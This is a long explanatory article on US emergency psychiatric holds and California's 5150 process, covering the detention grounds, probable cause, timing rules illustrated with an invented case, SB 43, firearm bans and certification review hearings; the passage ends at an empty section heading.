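# Emergency psychiatric holds before judicial review

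## What an emergency hold is and why the hearing comes later

An emergency psychiatric hold is a brief detention for psychiatric evaluation. A police officer, clinician or other person authorized by law can impose one without the detained person's consent, usually before a court has heard the case. Every US state has a law allowing these holds. California's, the best known, is called a "5150" after the section of the state code that authorizes it, and lasts up to 72 hours. Other states use names such as temporary detention order or emergency petition.

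Unlike an arrest, an emergency hold does not require suspicion of a crime, even where the same officers carry it out. The usual grounds are a mental illness together with danger to the person or to others. Many states also allow a hold for grave disability, which means that the person cannot meet basic needs such as food and shelter because of the disorder. A hold differs from voluntary admission, which requires the patient's agreement, but the difference is not always clear in practice. A person already on a hold may agree to stay in the hospital knowing that the staff will otherwise ask a court to keep them there.

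Civil commitment is the longer involuntary hospitalization that a court or similar body orders or confirms after a hearing. *Involuntary Civil Commitment* (Rogers, 2023) explains that state law mostly governs the process, within the limits of the Fourteenth Amendment's due process clause. Many researchers use "civil commitment" for both the hold and the longer hospitalization, which makes each harder to count.

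The Washington State Institute for Public Policy's *Involuntary Civil Commitments* (2015), a review of state practice for legislators, traces the power to commit people involuntarily to *parens patriae*, the doctrine that the state may step in for people who cannot make rational decisions or care for themselves. In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the US Supreme Court barred states from confining people for mental illness alone if they pose no danger and can live safely outside an institution. States then wrote criteria for dangerousness into their statutes.

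### The usual sequence

A hold begins when a relative or a doctor calls for help, or when an officer comes across someone in distress. Police can start a hold in every jurisdiction, according to *Involuntary commitment* (2026) by the Prison Policy Initiative, an advocacy group critical of the practice. Many states give the same power to doctors, psychologists and other clinicians. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy also counted 39 states in which an "interested" adult could apply to a court for someone else's emergency detention. If the court issues an order, officers usually collect the person.

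Police often take the person into custody and transport them, no matter who made the report. Swartz, Moore and Lazar (2025) note in *State Laws on Law Enforcement Custody and Transportation* that many statutes assign both tasks to officers, and that this can traumatize the people they pick up.

At the hospital, a clinician examines the person. Most states required this within 24 hours of arrival when the Washington institute compared the statutes; Massachusetts allowed two hours and Nebraska 36. The hospital releases anyone who does not meet the legal criteria, while a person who does may agree to a voluntary admission. If they don't agree, the clinician seeks longer detention, in most states by petitioning a court, and the person waits in the facility for the hearing. A hold authorizes detention and examination, but states differ on whether staff may also medicate the person against their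 will.

### The argument for acting first

MindSite News, in *In Pittsburgh, Involuntary Psych Hospitalizations Do More Harm Than Good*, describes the idea common to all these laws: it is better to hospitalize someone who seems to be a threat than to let the harm happen. That alone does not explain why the judge should come afterwards. The full argument needs four premises:

1. A person in a psychiatric crisis may kill or injure themselves or someone else within hours.
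2. A hearing takes days to prepare, because a clinician has to examine the person, a lawyer has to take instructions and witnesses have to come to court.
3. The detention is short, so a mistaken hold costs the person days of liberty and not months.
4. An independent reviewer looks at the case soon afterwards and can end the detention.

If all four are true, the state should detain the person before the hearing, because waiting risks an irreversible harm to avoid a limited one.

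The urgency is clearer when someone is threatening suicide than when someone slowly stops looking after themselves, yet the Washington institute found grave-disability language in the commitment laws of 46 states. Only ten states explicitly required harm to be "imminent" before an emergency detention. Most of the others had looser wording to the same effect, such as harm in the near future.

Under any legal standard, a system of emergency holds will detain some people who would have been safe and release some who go on to hurt themselves or others. Lowering the standard for detention reduces wrongful releases but increases wrongful holds. Better information about the person can reduce both errors, but the decision to hold comes when the least information is available. An officer may have only a few minutes' observation and a relative's account to go on.

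Wrongful releases are also much easier to notice than wrongful holds. If a patient dies by suicide the day after discharge, the family and the hospital know of it. If clinicians hold someone who was never in danger, that person goes home unharmed after three days, just as they would after a successful hold. To tell the two apart, researchers have to compare people who were held with similar people who were released, as one study in Pennsylvania did with patients about whom doctors disagreed. Such studies are rare. *Taking an Evidence-Based Approach to Involuntary Psychiatric Hospitalization* calls for systematic data collection now that there are efforts across the country to use involuntary hospitalization more.

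### What state laws allow

The length of the detention and how soon anyone reviews it depend on the state. Hedman and colleagues (2016) coded the emergency-hold statutes of all 50 states and the District of Columbia as they stood in November 2014. The maximum lengths in those statutes ranged from 23 hours in North Dakota to ten days in New Hampshire and Rhode Island, according to Lee's doctoral dissertation, *State Laws on the Court Involvement during Initial Civil Commitment Proceedings* (2022). The most common limit was 72 hours, which applied in 22 states. LawAtlas' *Short-Term Emergency Commitment Laws* (2016), a summary of the same data set, lists those states.

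*Reasonable or Random*, an article on the history of the 72-hour limit, traces it to California's Lanterman-Petris-Short Act of 1967, which other states used as a model. A commentator wrote in 1979 that nobody had successfully challenged the 72-hour period on constitutional grounds, though New York's longer wait led to litigation.

Hedman and colleagues also found that 22 states required a judge to approve the hold at some point. (These are not the same 22 states as those with 72-hour holds.) Only nine required approval before admission: Arkansas, Colorado, Florida, Kentucky, Maryland, Mississippi, New York, Vermont and Virginia. In the other 13, approval came after admission. In both groups the judge decided ex parte, meaning that the judge heard only one side and the detained person was neither present nor represented.

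A hearing with both sides present takes days, but a judge can read a sworn statement in much less time, and nine state legislatures thought this workable before admission. The requirement has gaps even in those states. Hedman and colleagues also indicated that in the same nine states a person could be placed under a hold if a health care professional found that the criteria were met, and Lee criticizes them for not clarifying whether any state leaves the decision to the court alone. In Virginia, an officer can take a person into custody without a magistrate's order. In Maryland, a judge must endorse a petition from a relative or neighbor, but not one from a police officer or health professional.

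The survey describes the law as it stood more than a decade ago. Lee's own coding of statutes in force in September and October 2021 updates part of it and uses a more useful measure, the number of days that can pass between the start of detention and the first hearing. This ranged from 1 to 34 days, with a median of 7. In Colorado and New York, a hearing took place only if the detained person or their lawyer asked for one.

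Comparing these figures with the LawAtlas list shows that a "72-hour" limit may be a poor guide to the wait for a hearing. Wisconsin, Connecticut and Louisiana all had 72-hour limits. Wisconsin required the first hearing within 72 hours of custody. Connecticut required it within 25 days, although a person who asked for a hearing had to get one within 72 hours, excluding weekends and holidays. Louisiana allowed 34 days, or five days from the filing of a request. The argument for holding someone before a hearing is much stronger in Wisconsin than in Louisiana, particularly when the patient is too ill to request one.

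Lee also compared the length of the wait with psychiatric hospital admissions across 36 states in 2018. After she adjusted for the supply of inpatient and community services, each additional day before the required hearing was associated with 7 to 10 percent fewer admissions. Clinicians with more time may be able to stabilize people and discharge them without seeking commitment, which could explain the result. But the admissions data do not separate involuntary patients from voluntary ones, the sample is small, and Lee does not treat the result as conclusive.

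North Dakota had the shortest limit in the 2016 survey. The *North Dakota Treatment Law Report Card* (2026), by the Treatment Advocacy Center, an advocacy group that favors broader commitment laws, gives a maximum of 72 hours, or five business days once someone has filed a petition. The 72-hour limit is about three times the survey's figure, but the difference may partly reflect what each source counted. A table by the North Dakota Legislative Council (2016) gives 23 hours under one section of the state code, and the center cites the next section.

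Such disagreements appear throughout the literature. The Washington institute counted 28 states with 72-hour holds, while the Hedman survey counted 22. The Legislative Council's table lists 72 hours for Rhode Island, but the Hedman survey lists ten days. New Hampshire had the longest hold in the country in the Hedman survey and the shortest, six hours, in a 2020 report by the Treatment Advocacy Center. According to Lee, both were right, because police could keep a person in protective custody for up to six hours until an examination, and the emergency admission that might follow could last ten days. The Treatment Advocacy Center's *Grading the States* (2023) gives a rough national picture, finding that a "robust majority" of states allow at least 72 hours.

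### How many people states hold

Nobody knows exactly how many people are placed on emergency holds each year. The most careful estimate comes from Lee and Cohen (2021), *Incidences of Involuntary Psychiatric Detentions in 25 U.S. States*. Between 2015 and 2020, they searched the websites of state health departments and courts for annual counts and found figures for 38 states. They excluded 13 states, mostly because the counts were not defined or included criminal cases. They sorted the counts from the remaining 25 into emergency and longer-term detentions and divided them by Census population figures to get rates.

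In the 22 states with continuous data, the average state rate of emergency detention rose 13 percent, from 273 per 100,000 people in 2012 to 309 in 2016, while the average state's population grew by 4 percent. The median rates were much lower, at 174 and 196, because a few states with very high rates raised the averages. The lowest rate was 29 per 100,000, in Connecticut in 2015, and the highest was 966, in Florida in 2018.

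In 2014, the 24 states with usable counts, home to 52 percent of the US population, recorded 591,402 emergency detentions. If the rest of the country had detained people at the same rate, the national total would have been about 1.14 million. This is a simple extrapolation, and five states accounted for four fifths of the detentions in the sample. MindSite News, citing a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, gives a similar figure of 1.2 million a year, which it presents as very rough and a likely underestimate.

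The 33-fold gap between Connecticut and Florida is not a reliable measure of how readily each state detains people, because states reported their figures differently. Fifteen of the 25 states did not separate short detentions from long ones, so Lee and Cohen treated everything those states reported as an emergency detention. Most states counted detentions, but a few counted people, which gives a lower figure when some people are detained more than once. In Florida, the number of people was about 78 percent of the number of detentions. Some states' counts may also have left out whole categories of hospital. Colorado's published counts excluded facilities without a state designation, and when the state began collecting those figures, it recorded 18,701 further holds at 75 such facilities between May and December 2018.

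No federal data set supplies the missing numbers. The FBI's background-check system for gun buyers holds about six million mental health records, but it does not separate commitments from other court findings or give their dates. A federal survey of treatment facilities counts involuntary patients on a single day, so it cannot provide an annual total. The association of state mental health directors has asked its members for numbers, but its 2015 total for nine states was 190,000, while Lee and Cohen found 290,000 for the same states and year.

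A newer study by Mustafa Karakus of the research firm Westat and colleagues covers more states, with data for 2010 to 2022 from 32 states and the District of Columbia. In *Involuntary Inpatient Civil Commitment* (2025), they report that rates rose significantly in nine states and the District and fell significantly in none. Psychiatric News' *Civil Commitment Rates Vary Dramatically Across States* (2025) gives their average as 214 per 100,000, with Tennessee lowest at 13.5 and Florida highest at 876. The researchers attribute most of that spread to record-keeping. Health authorities reported higher rates than courts did, and in seven of the 18 states without data, officials said that no state office tracked commitments. The average is lower than the earlier study's, but the two studies covered different states and counted different things, so the difference is not evidence of a decline since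 2016.

Lee and Cohen found that in the eight states that reported longer-term detentions separately, the rate of those detentions averaged 42 percent of the emergency rate, ranging from 13 percent in Missouri to 108 percent in Vermont. If that average is roughly typical, more than half of emergency holds end without a longer detention. Where state law does not require a judge to approve the hold itself, many people whose holds end this way will go home without any court having considered whether the hold was justified. Their main protections are the standard that the officer or clinician applied at the start and the time limit on the hold.

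### Questions to ask of any system

Since labels such as "72-hour hold" cover such different arrangements, a comparison between legal systems has to go through the same points each time:

- Who decides to detain: an officer, a clinician, a magistrate, or some combination?
- On what evidence? The usual bar is probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe the legal criteria are met. It is lower than proof at a trial.
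- When does the clock start? It may be at custody, at arrival or later. In Washington, the 24 hours allowed for an evaluation began only after medical clearance.
- How long does it run, and do weekends and holidays count?
- Who reviews the detention, and does the review happen automatically or only on request? Lee found that California, Nebraska and South Dakota let someone other than a judge conduct the hearing.
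- What happens if nobody acts in time? The person may have to go free when the period expires. In some states, though, filing a petition is enough to authorize further detention until the hearing, so the hospital can meet its deadline with paperwork while the patient goes on waiting for a judge.

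## California's 5150 hold: the first 72 hours

Section 5150 is part of the Lanterman-Petris-Short Act of 1967. The San Francisco Department of Public Health's *Involuntary Detention Training* (2026), a course for people seeking authority to place holds in that city, lists ending "inappropriate, indefinite and involuntary commitment" first among the Act's aims, which also include prompt evaluation, judicial review and public safety. In place of open-ended confinement, the Act created a series of detentions, each with its own criteria, maximum length and means of challenge. The 5150 hold is the first of these and the only one that a police officer can start.

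### Who may detain

Section 5150 of California's Welfare and Institutions Code allows certain people to place someone on a hold without a judge's involvement. They are peace officers, the professional in charge of a designated facility (a hospital or unit the county has approved to evaluate and treat people on holds), that facility's attending staff, designated members of mobile crisis teams, and other professionals the county designates.

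Police officers can place a 5150 hold once they finish their basic training course. Clinicians need the county's permission, and each county sets its own terms. San Diego County Behavioral Health Services' *Welfare and Institutions Code § 5150 Training and Operations Manual* (2026) requires most applicants to have two years' recent experience with seriously mentally ill patients and to score at least 85 percent on an exam. In San Francisco, the pass mark is 80 percent and certification lasts up to three years. The San Francisco Department of Public Health certifies some fire department paramedics but no private practitioners, so a paramedic there may be able to place a hold when the patient's own private psychiatrist cannot.

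### The three grounds

A hold requires at least one of three grounds: danger to self, danger to others or grave disability.

California law does not define danger to self or danger to others, and nobody has to show that the person intended harm. San Diego County Behavioral Health Services' examples of danger to self include deliberate self-injury, behavior that puts the person in harm's way, and symptoms that make self-harm more likely. Threats to property do not necessarily amount to danger to others. Since 2016, the officer or clinician has also had to consider more than imminent harm, which makes the rule looser than in states whose statutes explicitly require imminence.

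For decades, California's test of grave disability covered only food, clothing and shelter, until SB 43 added personal safety and necessary medical care in 2023. In the San Diego manual's examples for the older needs, someone who cannot tell food from other objects may qualify, as may someone who refuses available housing because of an unfounded fear that the FBI has wiretapped it. A homeless person who can explain how they find shelter would not qualify on that evidence, nor would someone who can survive safely with help from willing relatives or friends. The manual also cites *Conservatorship of Walker* (1987) for the rule that people who are not dangerous and can meet their basic needs may refuse treatment, even if they have a diagnosis.

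The danger or disability must also result from a "mental health disorder," a term the code does not define. The officer describes words, actions or emotions that are bizarre or out of place and explains how they relate to the danger, but does not have to diagnose a disorder. A psychiatric history is not enough by itself. If a man with schizophrenia threatens a neighbor over a parking space, he may well be dangerous, but a 5150 hold requires some sign that the threat came from his illness.

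### Probable cause

The officer or clinician must have probable cause to believe that the person meets the criteria. The standard explanation of probable cause comes from *People v. Triplett*, a 1983 California Court of Appeal decision. The officer must know of facts that would lead "a person of ordinary care and prudence" to believe, or strongly suspect, that the person has a mental disorder and is dangerous or gravely disabled. The officer must also be able to state those facts and show that the belief is a reasonable inference from them.

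Because a strong suspicion is enough, a hold can be lawful even if the person was never in danger. But the suspicion must rest on specific facts. If an officer writes only that a woman "seemed suicidal," nobody can check the claim later. A reviewer can judge whether the hold was reasonable if the officer records that she told her brother at noon that she would take the pills in her bag, and that the bag contained 60 tablets.

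The *Triplett* test combines two standards from criminal law. The "strong suspicion" wording is California's usual test for an arrest. The requirement of "specific and articulable facts" comes from *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), in which the US Supreme Court allowed police to make street stops on less than probable cause, though those stops are brief and a 5150 hold can last three days.

The officer can rely on facts from relatives and caregivers without witnessing any of the behavior. The officer must also consider the history of the person's disorder if it has a reasonable bearing on the decision. Anyone who intentionally gives a false statement is liable in a civil action. The officer or clinician must still evaluate the person face to face, although San Diego accepts a video evaluation.

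### The application and the advisements

The officer or clinician then fills out a written application describing how the person came to their attention and the grounds for probable cause. People often call this form a "72-hour hold," but San Diego County Behavioral Health Services stresses that it is a request for a designated facility to assess the person and does not itself hospitalize anyone. The facility's clinicians must decide whether they can treat the person properly without detention and, if so, offer voluntary services. The person therefore gets a second assessment before admission, but from a clinician rather than a court.

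The law also requires the officer to begin by giving their name and agency, telling the person "You are not under criminal arrest," and naming the facility where mental health professionals will examine them. A person detained at home may bring a few personal items, make a phone call and leave a note.

Admission staff give a second advisement, orally and in writing. It covers the facts behind the hold, the time the 72 hours began, the possibility of medication and the phone number of the county patients' rights advocate. It also covers the person's right to a lawyer and a hearing if the detention goes beyond 72 hours. Neither advisement mentions habeas corpus, a request for a court to decide whether a detention is lawful, even though the San Diego manual confirms that a person on a 5150 hold can file one at any time.

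### When the 72 hours start

The 72 hours begin when the officer or clinician first detains the person. AB 2275, in force since January 2023, added this rule to section 5150. Section 5151, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 5151*, applies the same starting point to people admitted to a facility. If the period began at admission, a person could spend a day or more in a police car and an emergency department before the 72 hours started.

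The following invented case shows how the hours run. Marta has not slept for four days, and her brother has called 911.

| Time | Hours used | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 4:20 pm | None | An officer finds Marta barefoot on a freeway ramp. She says that cars cannot hurt her. Her brother says that voices have told her to walk into traffic. |
| Monday, 4:40 pm | 0:00 | The officer takes her into custody and gives the first advisement. The 72 hours begin. |
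| Monday, 5:30 pm | 0:50 | They reach the nearest emergency department, because Marta has a deep cut on her foot. The hospital is not a designated facility. |
| Monday, 9:00 pm | 4:20 | The physician has treated the cut and considers her medically stable. Staff have been calling psychiatric facilities since 6:30 pm. |
| Tuesday, 1:00 pm | 20:20 | An ambulance takes her to a designated facility. |
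| Tuesday, 3:00 pm | 22:20 | A clinician finds that she is a danger to herself. She refuses voluntary treatment, and the facility admits her. |
| Wednesday, 10:00 am | 41:20 | A psychiatrist examines her again and may release her if she no longer needs evaluation or treatment. |
| Thursday, 4:40 pm | 72:00 | The hold expires. |

By 4:40 pm on Thursday, the facility must release Marta unless she agrees to stay or its clinicians have certified her for up to 14 more days. It cannot use a second 5150 to start another 72-hour period during the same admission. If the period had started at admission, the hold would have lasted until 3 pm on Friday. The earlier start keeps the delay before admission from lengthening Marta's detention, but it leaves the psychiatric staff less than 50 hours to evaluate and treat her.

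A facility may exclude Saturdays, Sundays and holidays from the 72 hours, but only if the state certifies that it cannot reasonably provide evaluation and treatment on those days. At such a facility, a hold that began at 4:40 pm on a Friday could last until 4:40 pm on Wednesday. In San Diego, weekends and holidays count toward the 72 hours.

If a psychiatrist wants to release a patient early and a colleague objects, the hold continues unless the medical director, or a psychiatrist acting for the director, agrees to the release. A facility that follows the release rules is not liable for what the person does afterwards. This removes one reason for doctors to keep a patient as a precaution, although they may still worry about the patient dying or about being blamed for it.

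### What a hospital without designation may do

The emergency department in Marta's case cannot complete the 5150 process, since only a designated facility can admit her under it. Section 1799.111 of the Health and Safety Code instead protects the hospital and its staff from civil and criminal liability for detaining her for up to 24 hours. Four conditions apply:

- A physician or qualified psychologist believes that she is dangerous or gravely disabled because of a mental health disorder, and that the hospital cannot safely release her.
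- Staff have made and documented repeated, unsuccessful efforts to find her treatment. They must start calling as soon as the physician can estimate when she will be stable enough to transfer, and cannot wait until she is stable.
- There is probable cause for the detention.
- The detention does not exceed 24 hours.

After eight hours, the hospital must meet two more conditions. The physician or psychologist must still believe that she is dangerous or gravely disabled, and the delay must come from her need for continuing care, observation or treatment that the hospital is providing. Read literally, the second condition does not cover a patient who is ready to leave but has no psychiatric bed to go to, which is a common cause of boarding in other states. A hospital that kept Marta overnight for that reason alone might lose its protection at 1:30 am, eight hours after she arrived.

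Section 1799.111 also lets hospitals detain a patient who arrives without a 5150. If an authorized person later places a hold, up to 24 hours of that detention count toward the 72. After 20 hours of detention in an emergency department, for example, the hold could last up to 52 more hours.

If a person is still waiting for a bed in a designated facility after 72 hours, the hospital must notify the patients' rights advocate. The person then has a right to a hearing within seven days of the first detention, according to the San Francisco Department of Public Health. The notice and the hearing alert someone outside the hospital to the long wait, but neither gives the person a bed or automatically ends the detention.

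### The effect on gun ownership

If a designated facility assesses and admits someone as a danger to self or others during a 5150 hold, that person may not own, possess or buy a firearm for five years after release. The facility reports the admission to the Department of Justice on the same day and must tell the person about the ban before or at discharge. Marta would be subject to the ban even if the psychiatrist released her on Wednesday morning.

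An admission for grave disability alone does not trigger the five-year ban. Neither does an officer's application if the facility does not admit the person. Certification for a longer stay does trigger it, whichever of the three grounds applies. Since 2020, California has imposed a lifetime ban on anyone admitted for danger to self or others more than once within 12 months.

Federal law has a separate lifetime firearm ban for people "committed to a mental institution." According to San Diego County Behavioral Health Services, the federal Department of Justice applies it to people who lose their certification review hearing, where an independent officer decides whether there is probable cause to keep them. The federal ban therefore follows an independent review, while California's first five-year ban can begin on clinicians' findings alone. This means a mistaken hold can lead to a five-year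 firearm ban as well as a few days of detention.

### SB 43 and the wider meaning of grave disability

SB 43, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2023, added personal safety and necessary medical care to the list of basic needs. It also allowed grave disability to result from a severe substance use disorder alone. Under the old law, chronic alcoholism was the only addiction that could qualify.

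Under the new terms, a substance use disorder is "severe" if the person has at least six of the eleven symptoms in the psychiatric diagnostic manual. Personal safety means the ability to survive safely in the community without involuntary detention or treatment. Necessary medical care is care for an existing physical condition that would otherwise deteriorate and probably cause serious bodily injury. A person might qualify for neglecting an infection that could lead to the loss of a leg, but would not qualify for neglecting a mild skin complaint.

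SB 43 left the danger grounds unchanged. If methamphetamine use alone makes a man threaten strangers, an officer cannot hold him as a danger to others under section 5150, because the danger has to result from a mental health disorder. The officer could still hold him as gravely disabled if a severe addiction left him unable to keep himself safe. The wider definition of grave disability does not apply to holds for minors.

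Counties could postpone the change until January 2026. San Diego adopted it in January 2025, Santa Barbara in July 2025 and Orange County in January 2026. For *This law was supposed to force more Californians into mental health treatment* (2026), CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom, asked the 25 most populous counties how many people were under one-year mental health conservatorships just before the law took effect there and how many were at the time of the request. In a conservatorship, a judge appoints someone to take charge of the person's treatment. Nineteen counties supplied comparable figures, most of them for September 2026.

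Song (2026) reported in *California Mental Health Reform* that the total had risen by only 4 percent. In 12 of the 19 counties, the number rose by less than 5 percent or fell. It rose by 2 percent in Orange County and fell by 1 percent in Santa Barbara. Three counties had placed a total of six people under conservatorship solely because of a substance use disorder.

Short holds increased more in some counties. Los Angeles County issued over 500 holds citing severe substance use disorder between January and June 2026. San Mateo County recorded over 25 percent more 72-hour holds in its first six months under SB 43 than in the previous six, according to Focal News' *California's Expanded Conservatorship Law Yields Modest Gains, Data Shows* (2026).

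County officials say many people held because of addiction can look after themselves again once the drugs wear off, so they no longer meet the criteria for longer detention and go home. They say a person with untreated schizophrenia is less likely to improve that much in 72 hours.

The figures do not show what effect SB 43 had. CalMatters compared two dates without a control group of unaffected counties, and some counties had used the new definition for less than a year. Several counties had improved their voluntary services around the same time, which could have reduced the need for conservatorships. Most counties do not record whether they relied on the new safety or medical-care criteria, so those cases cannot be identified in the totals. Still, the early numbers do not support predictions of a rapid, large increase in long-term compulsion.

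That increase may still come. Samuel Jain, an attorney at Disability Rights California, expects many more people to face involuntary treatment once new facilities open. Senator Roger Niello, a co-author of the law, also sees limited capacity as the obstacle, but he wants the state to pay for more treatment places. CalMatters found that every project funded by a state bond for treatment places and due to open in 2025 had been delayed or canceled.

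### Emergency physicians and the Los Angeles pilot

AB 416, a 2025 state law, made it possible for emergency physicians in private hospitals to be authorized to place holds, as staff in Los Angeles County's public hospitals already were, according to Random Lengths News. Some counties already allowed this. San Diego's board of supervisors made emergency physicians at general hospitals eligible in 2019, so the new law may matter most in counties that had not done the same.

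At least 35 private hospitals in Los Angeles County have no physician with the authority to place a 5150 hold, so when a patient in the emergency department may need one, staff call a county mobile crisis team and wait. On August 11, 2026, the county's supervisors approved a pilot to train physicians at the five private hospitals that call the teams most often. The mental health department must report to the supervisors within 120 days and prepare a plan to offer the training at all eligible private hospitals by the end of 2027.

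Supervisor Janice Hahn supports the pilot because she wants county teams to reach people at home or on the street sooner. The teams spend an average of 1,100 hours a month on hospital evaluations. The county has 71 teams, which it sends to mental health crises in place of armed officers. Mental health calls to the sheriff's department fell by 16 percent between 2023 and 2025, and arrests from those calls fell by 24 percent. The county credits its crisis system, but other changes may have contributed.

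The 1,100 hours the pilot could free would be about 2 percent of the teams' time if all 71 were on duty around the clock, or about 9 percent if each worked a 40-hour week. Patients already in the emergency department might benefit more immediately, since they would not have to wait for a team to arrive before a designated facility could consider them.

The change also removes an outsider from the decision. A county team is not affected by crowding in a particular emergency department, but a physician who works there may want to move a patient out, or may fear the consequences of sending one home. The designated facility must still make its own assessment, which limits the risk. Section 1799.111 already let these physicians detain patients for up to 24 hours, so the pilot gives them the authority to start a longer hold.

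### Too easy to impose, or too short to help

Critics of involuntary treatment think holds are too easy to impose, and the rules partly support this view. The law doesn't define danger, the evidence can be second-hand, no judge reviews the case beforehand, and an admission can lead to a five-year gun ban. Since 2019, California has also barred hospitals from requiring a hold before admitting patients who want to come in voluntarily, which suggests that some hospitals had used holds for administrative convenience.

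There is also doubt that forced treatment works for addiction. Michelle Cabrera, who heads the association of county behavioral health directors, told reporters that there was not "a tremendous amount of evidence" for it. Focal News notes that she cited research suggesting that forced treatment can lower drug tolerance and so raise the risk of overdose after release. This is a particular concern for the people SB 43 added to the law's scope.

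Other critics complain that the hold ends before it can do any good, and some mock it as the "72-second hold." Susan Partovi, a physician who has treated people on the streets and in clinics in Los Angeles for 23 years, describes repeatedly calling 911 to get patients hospitalized, without success. She writes in a letter to the *Los Angeles Times*, *I've tried to help the mentally ill on Skid Row* (Partovi, 2026), that the police expect anyone they do hospitalize to be back within a couple of days. She blames this on the lack of suitable housing with medical care and on a shortage of beds that forces clinicians to choose among patients.

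Her letter responded to *Authorities need more tools to help unhoused Californians who don't want help* (2026), a *Los Angeles Times* opinion piece by San José's mayor, Matt Mahan. In a pilot, his city and its county offered housing to 60 of the most vulnerable people living downtown. Twenty refused, and 15 of the 40 who accepted soon returned to the streets. Mahan concludes that the state needs at least 50 percent more treatment beds and stronger powers to compel care. The pilot shows how hard it is to help this group through voluntary offers, but it did not test compulsion, so it cannot show that stronger powers would have done better.

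A longer initial hold would not necessarily address the second complaint. Clinicians can already seek up to 14 more days for a patient who still meets the criteria. People who leave after 72 hours either no longer meet the criteria, as often happens when drugs wear off, or leave because clinicians do not pursue further detention. For the first group, discharge planning may help more than a longer hold. Since July 2023, facilities have had to prepare a care plan and book a first follow-up appointment before a person leaves a hold.

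Tony Pereyra's case shows that time in a locked facility may not be enough either. Police in Walnut Creek shot and killed him during a mental health crisis in February 2026, after his mother had spent months asking Contra Costa County to compel him to take medication. He had spent several months of 2025 in locked facilities under a temporary conservatorship. According to his mother, he came out without going back on clozapine, which he had taken for about 15 years while living independently and holding a job.

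## California after 72 hours: certification, hearing and habeas corpus

By the time a 5150 hold expires, the facility must have released the person, accepted them as a voluntary patient, certified them for up to 14 more days or referred them for a conservatorship, according to Disability Rights California's patient guide, *Understanding the Lanterman-Petris-Short (LPS) Act*. Certification leads to the first independent review that takes place whether or not the patient asks for it.

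### Certification

The facility's own clinicians certify a patient, and no judge has to approve their decision. Public.Law's *Welfare and Institutions Code section 5250*, which reproduces the statute as updated in January 2025, gives these conditions:

- The professional staff have evaluated the person and found them dangerous or gravely disabled because of a mental health disorder or chronic alcoholism.
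- Staff have advised the person to accept treatment, and the person is unwilling or unable to do so voluntarily.
- The county has designated the facility for intensive treatment, and the facility agrees to admit the person.

Help from relatives or friends counts against a finding of grave disability only if they state in writing that they are willing and able to give it. This spares families from declaring in public that nobody will help. However, the rule can hurt a patient whose sister would take her in but has not said so in writing. The rule still mentions only food, clothing and shelter, not the needs that SB 43 added.

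Two staff members sign the notice of certification, which must give specific reasons for the detention. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, explained in *Doe v. Gallinot* (1981) that at least one of them had to be a physician or psychologist who had evaluated the patient. Section 5254, in FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*, requires the person who delivers the notice to tell the patient about the coming hearing and the right to help in preparing for it.

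### The certification review hearing

Section 5256 requires a hearing within four days of certification. FindLaw's text as of January 2025 and Counsel Stack's *California § 5256* (2026) both give this deadline, and the latter lists AB 2275 of 2022 as the latest amendment. Only the patient, or the patient's attorney or advocate, can postpone the hearing. AB 2275 removed a sentence that allowed postponements of 48 hours or, in counties with 100,000 people or fewer, until the next scheduled hearing day.

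The hearing takes place at the treating facility, according to the online guide *LPS Administrative Facility-Based Hearings*, and is usually less formal than a court hearing. A court-appointed commissioner or referee, or a certification review hearing officer, may preside. Casemine's *Cal. Welf. and Inst. Code § 5256.1* lists physicians, psychologists, registered nurses, clinical social workers, lawyers and certified law students among those who can serve as hearing officers. The officer may therefore have clinical training but no legal training, or the reverse.

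An attorney or patients' rights advocate can help the patient prepare for the hearing and assist during it. The patient may present evidence, question the people who support the certification and make reasonable requests for facility staff to attend. If the patient has taken medication in the 24 hours before the hearing, the hearing officer must be told about it and its probable effects.

The burden is on the hospital to show probable cause for continuing the detention, the same standard the police officer needed for the original hold. A neutral person now applies that standard, with several days of observation to consider and the patient there to respond. Disability Rights California notes that objecting to treatment is not in itself evidence of a disorder or a need for commitment.

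If the officer does not find probable cause, the facility must release the patient. The *Summary of the Lanterman-Petris-Short (LPS) Act in San Diego County* (2021), a flow chart of the process, cites section 5256.5 for this rule. If the officer finds probable cause, the facility may keep the patient for the rest of the 14 days, though staff can release them sooner. After the 14 days, the emergency stage is over, and the facility needs a further certification, a court order or a conservatorship to keep the patient.

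### Marta's hearing

In the invented case of Marta, whom an officer found on a freeway ramp, the hold is due to expire at 4:40 pm on Thursday. At 2 pm that day she again refuses to stay voluntarily, and two clinicians certify her as a danger to herself. A nurse gives her a notice of the certification, which describes what she said on the ramp and her report on Wednesday night that the voices had come back. The facility has until Monday to hold the hearing.

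A patients' rights advocate meets Marta on Friday. At 10 am on Monday, in a meeting room on the ward, a psychiatrist presents the hospital's case to a hearing officer who is a lawyer. The advocate points out that Marta has slept for three nights and has not tried to hurt herself. The officer learns that Marta took an antipsychotic at 8 am, which may make her seem slower or calmer than usual. Marta says that she would never really walk into traffic. The psychiatrist replies that Marta told a nurse on Sunday that cars would stop for her.

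The officer could reasonably find probable cause based on Sunday's remark, and the facility may then keep Marta for up to ten more days. If the hospital's only evidence were the incident on the ramp a week earlier, its case would be much weaker, and she might go home that afternoon. Either way, she has been detained for almost seven days before anyone independent of the police and the hospitals has ruled on her case.

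### People still detained but not certified

Before 2023, the law required a hearing only after certification. The first draft of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2275* (2022) addressed people waiting for a place in a designated facility, whom hospitals kept on one 72-hour hold after another. They had no automatic hearing because nobody had certified them.

Section 5256 now covers anyone who remains detained under section 5150 without certification. They must have a hearing within seven days of when the detention began, unless they have asked for judicial review. The head of the designated facility must explain their rights to them. If they are held somewhere else, a person chosen by the county must do so. An attorney or county patients' rights advocate must also meet with them. The hearing follows the procedure used for certified patients. San Bernardino County's *Guidance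 for Detaining Persons by 5150 Application in Non-LPS Designated Facility* (2025) applies the rule to emergency departments, crisis stabilization units and crisis walk-in centers.

The amendment fits poorly with the 72-hour limit because it provides a hearing on day seven for people whose holds should have ended on day three. It gives them a review they previously lacked, but it is also written with the expectation that holds will exceed the limit. Section 5256 sets no limit on how long someone may wait for a bed if the hearing officer finds probable cause.

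### Why the hearing is automatic

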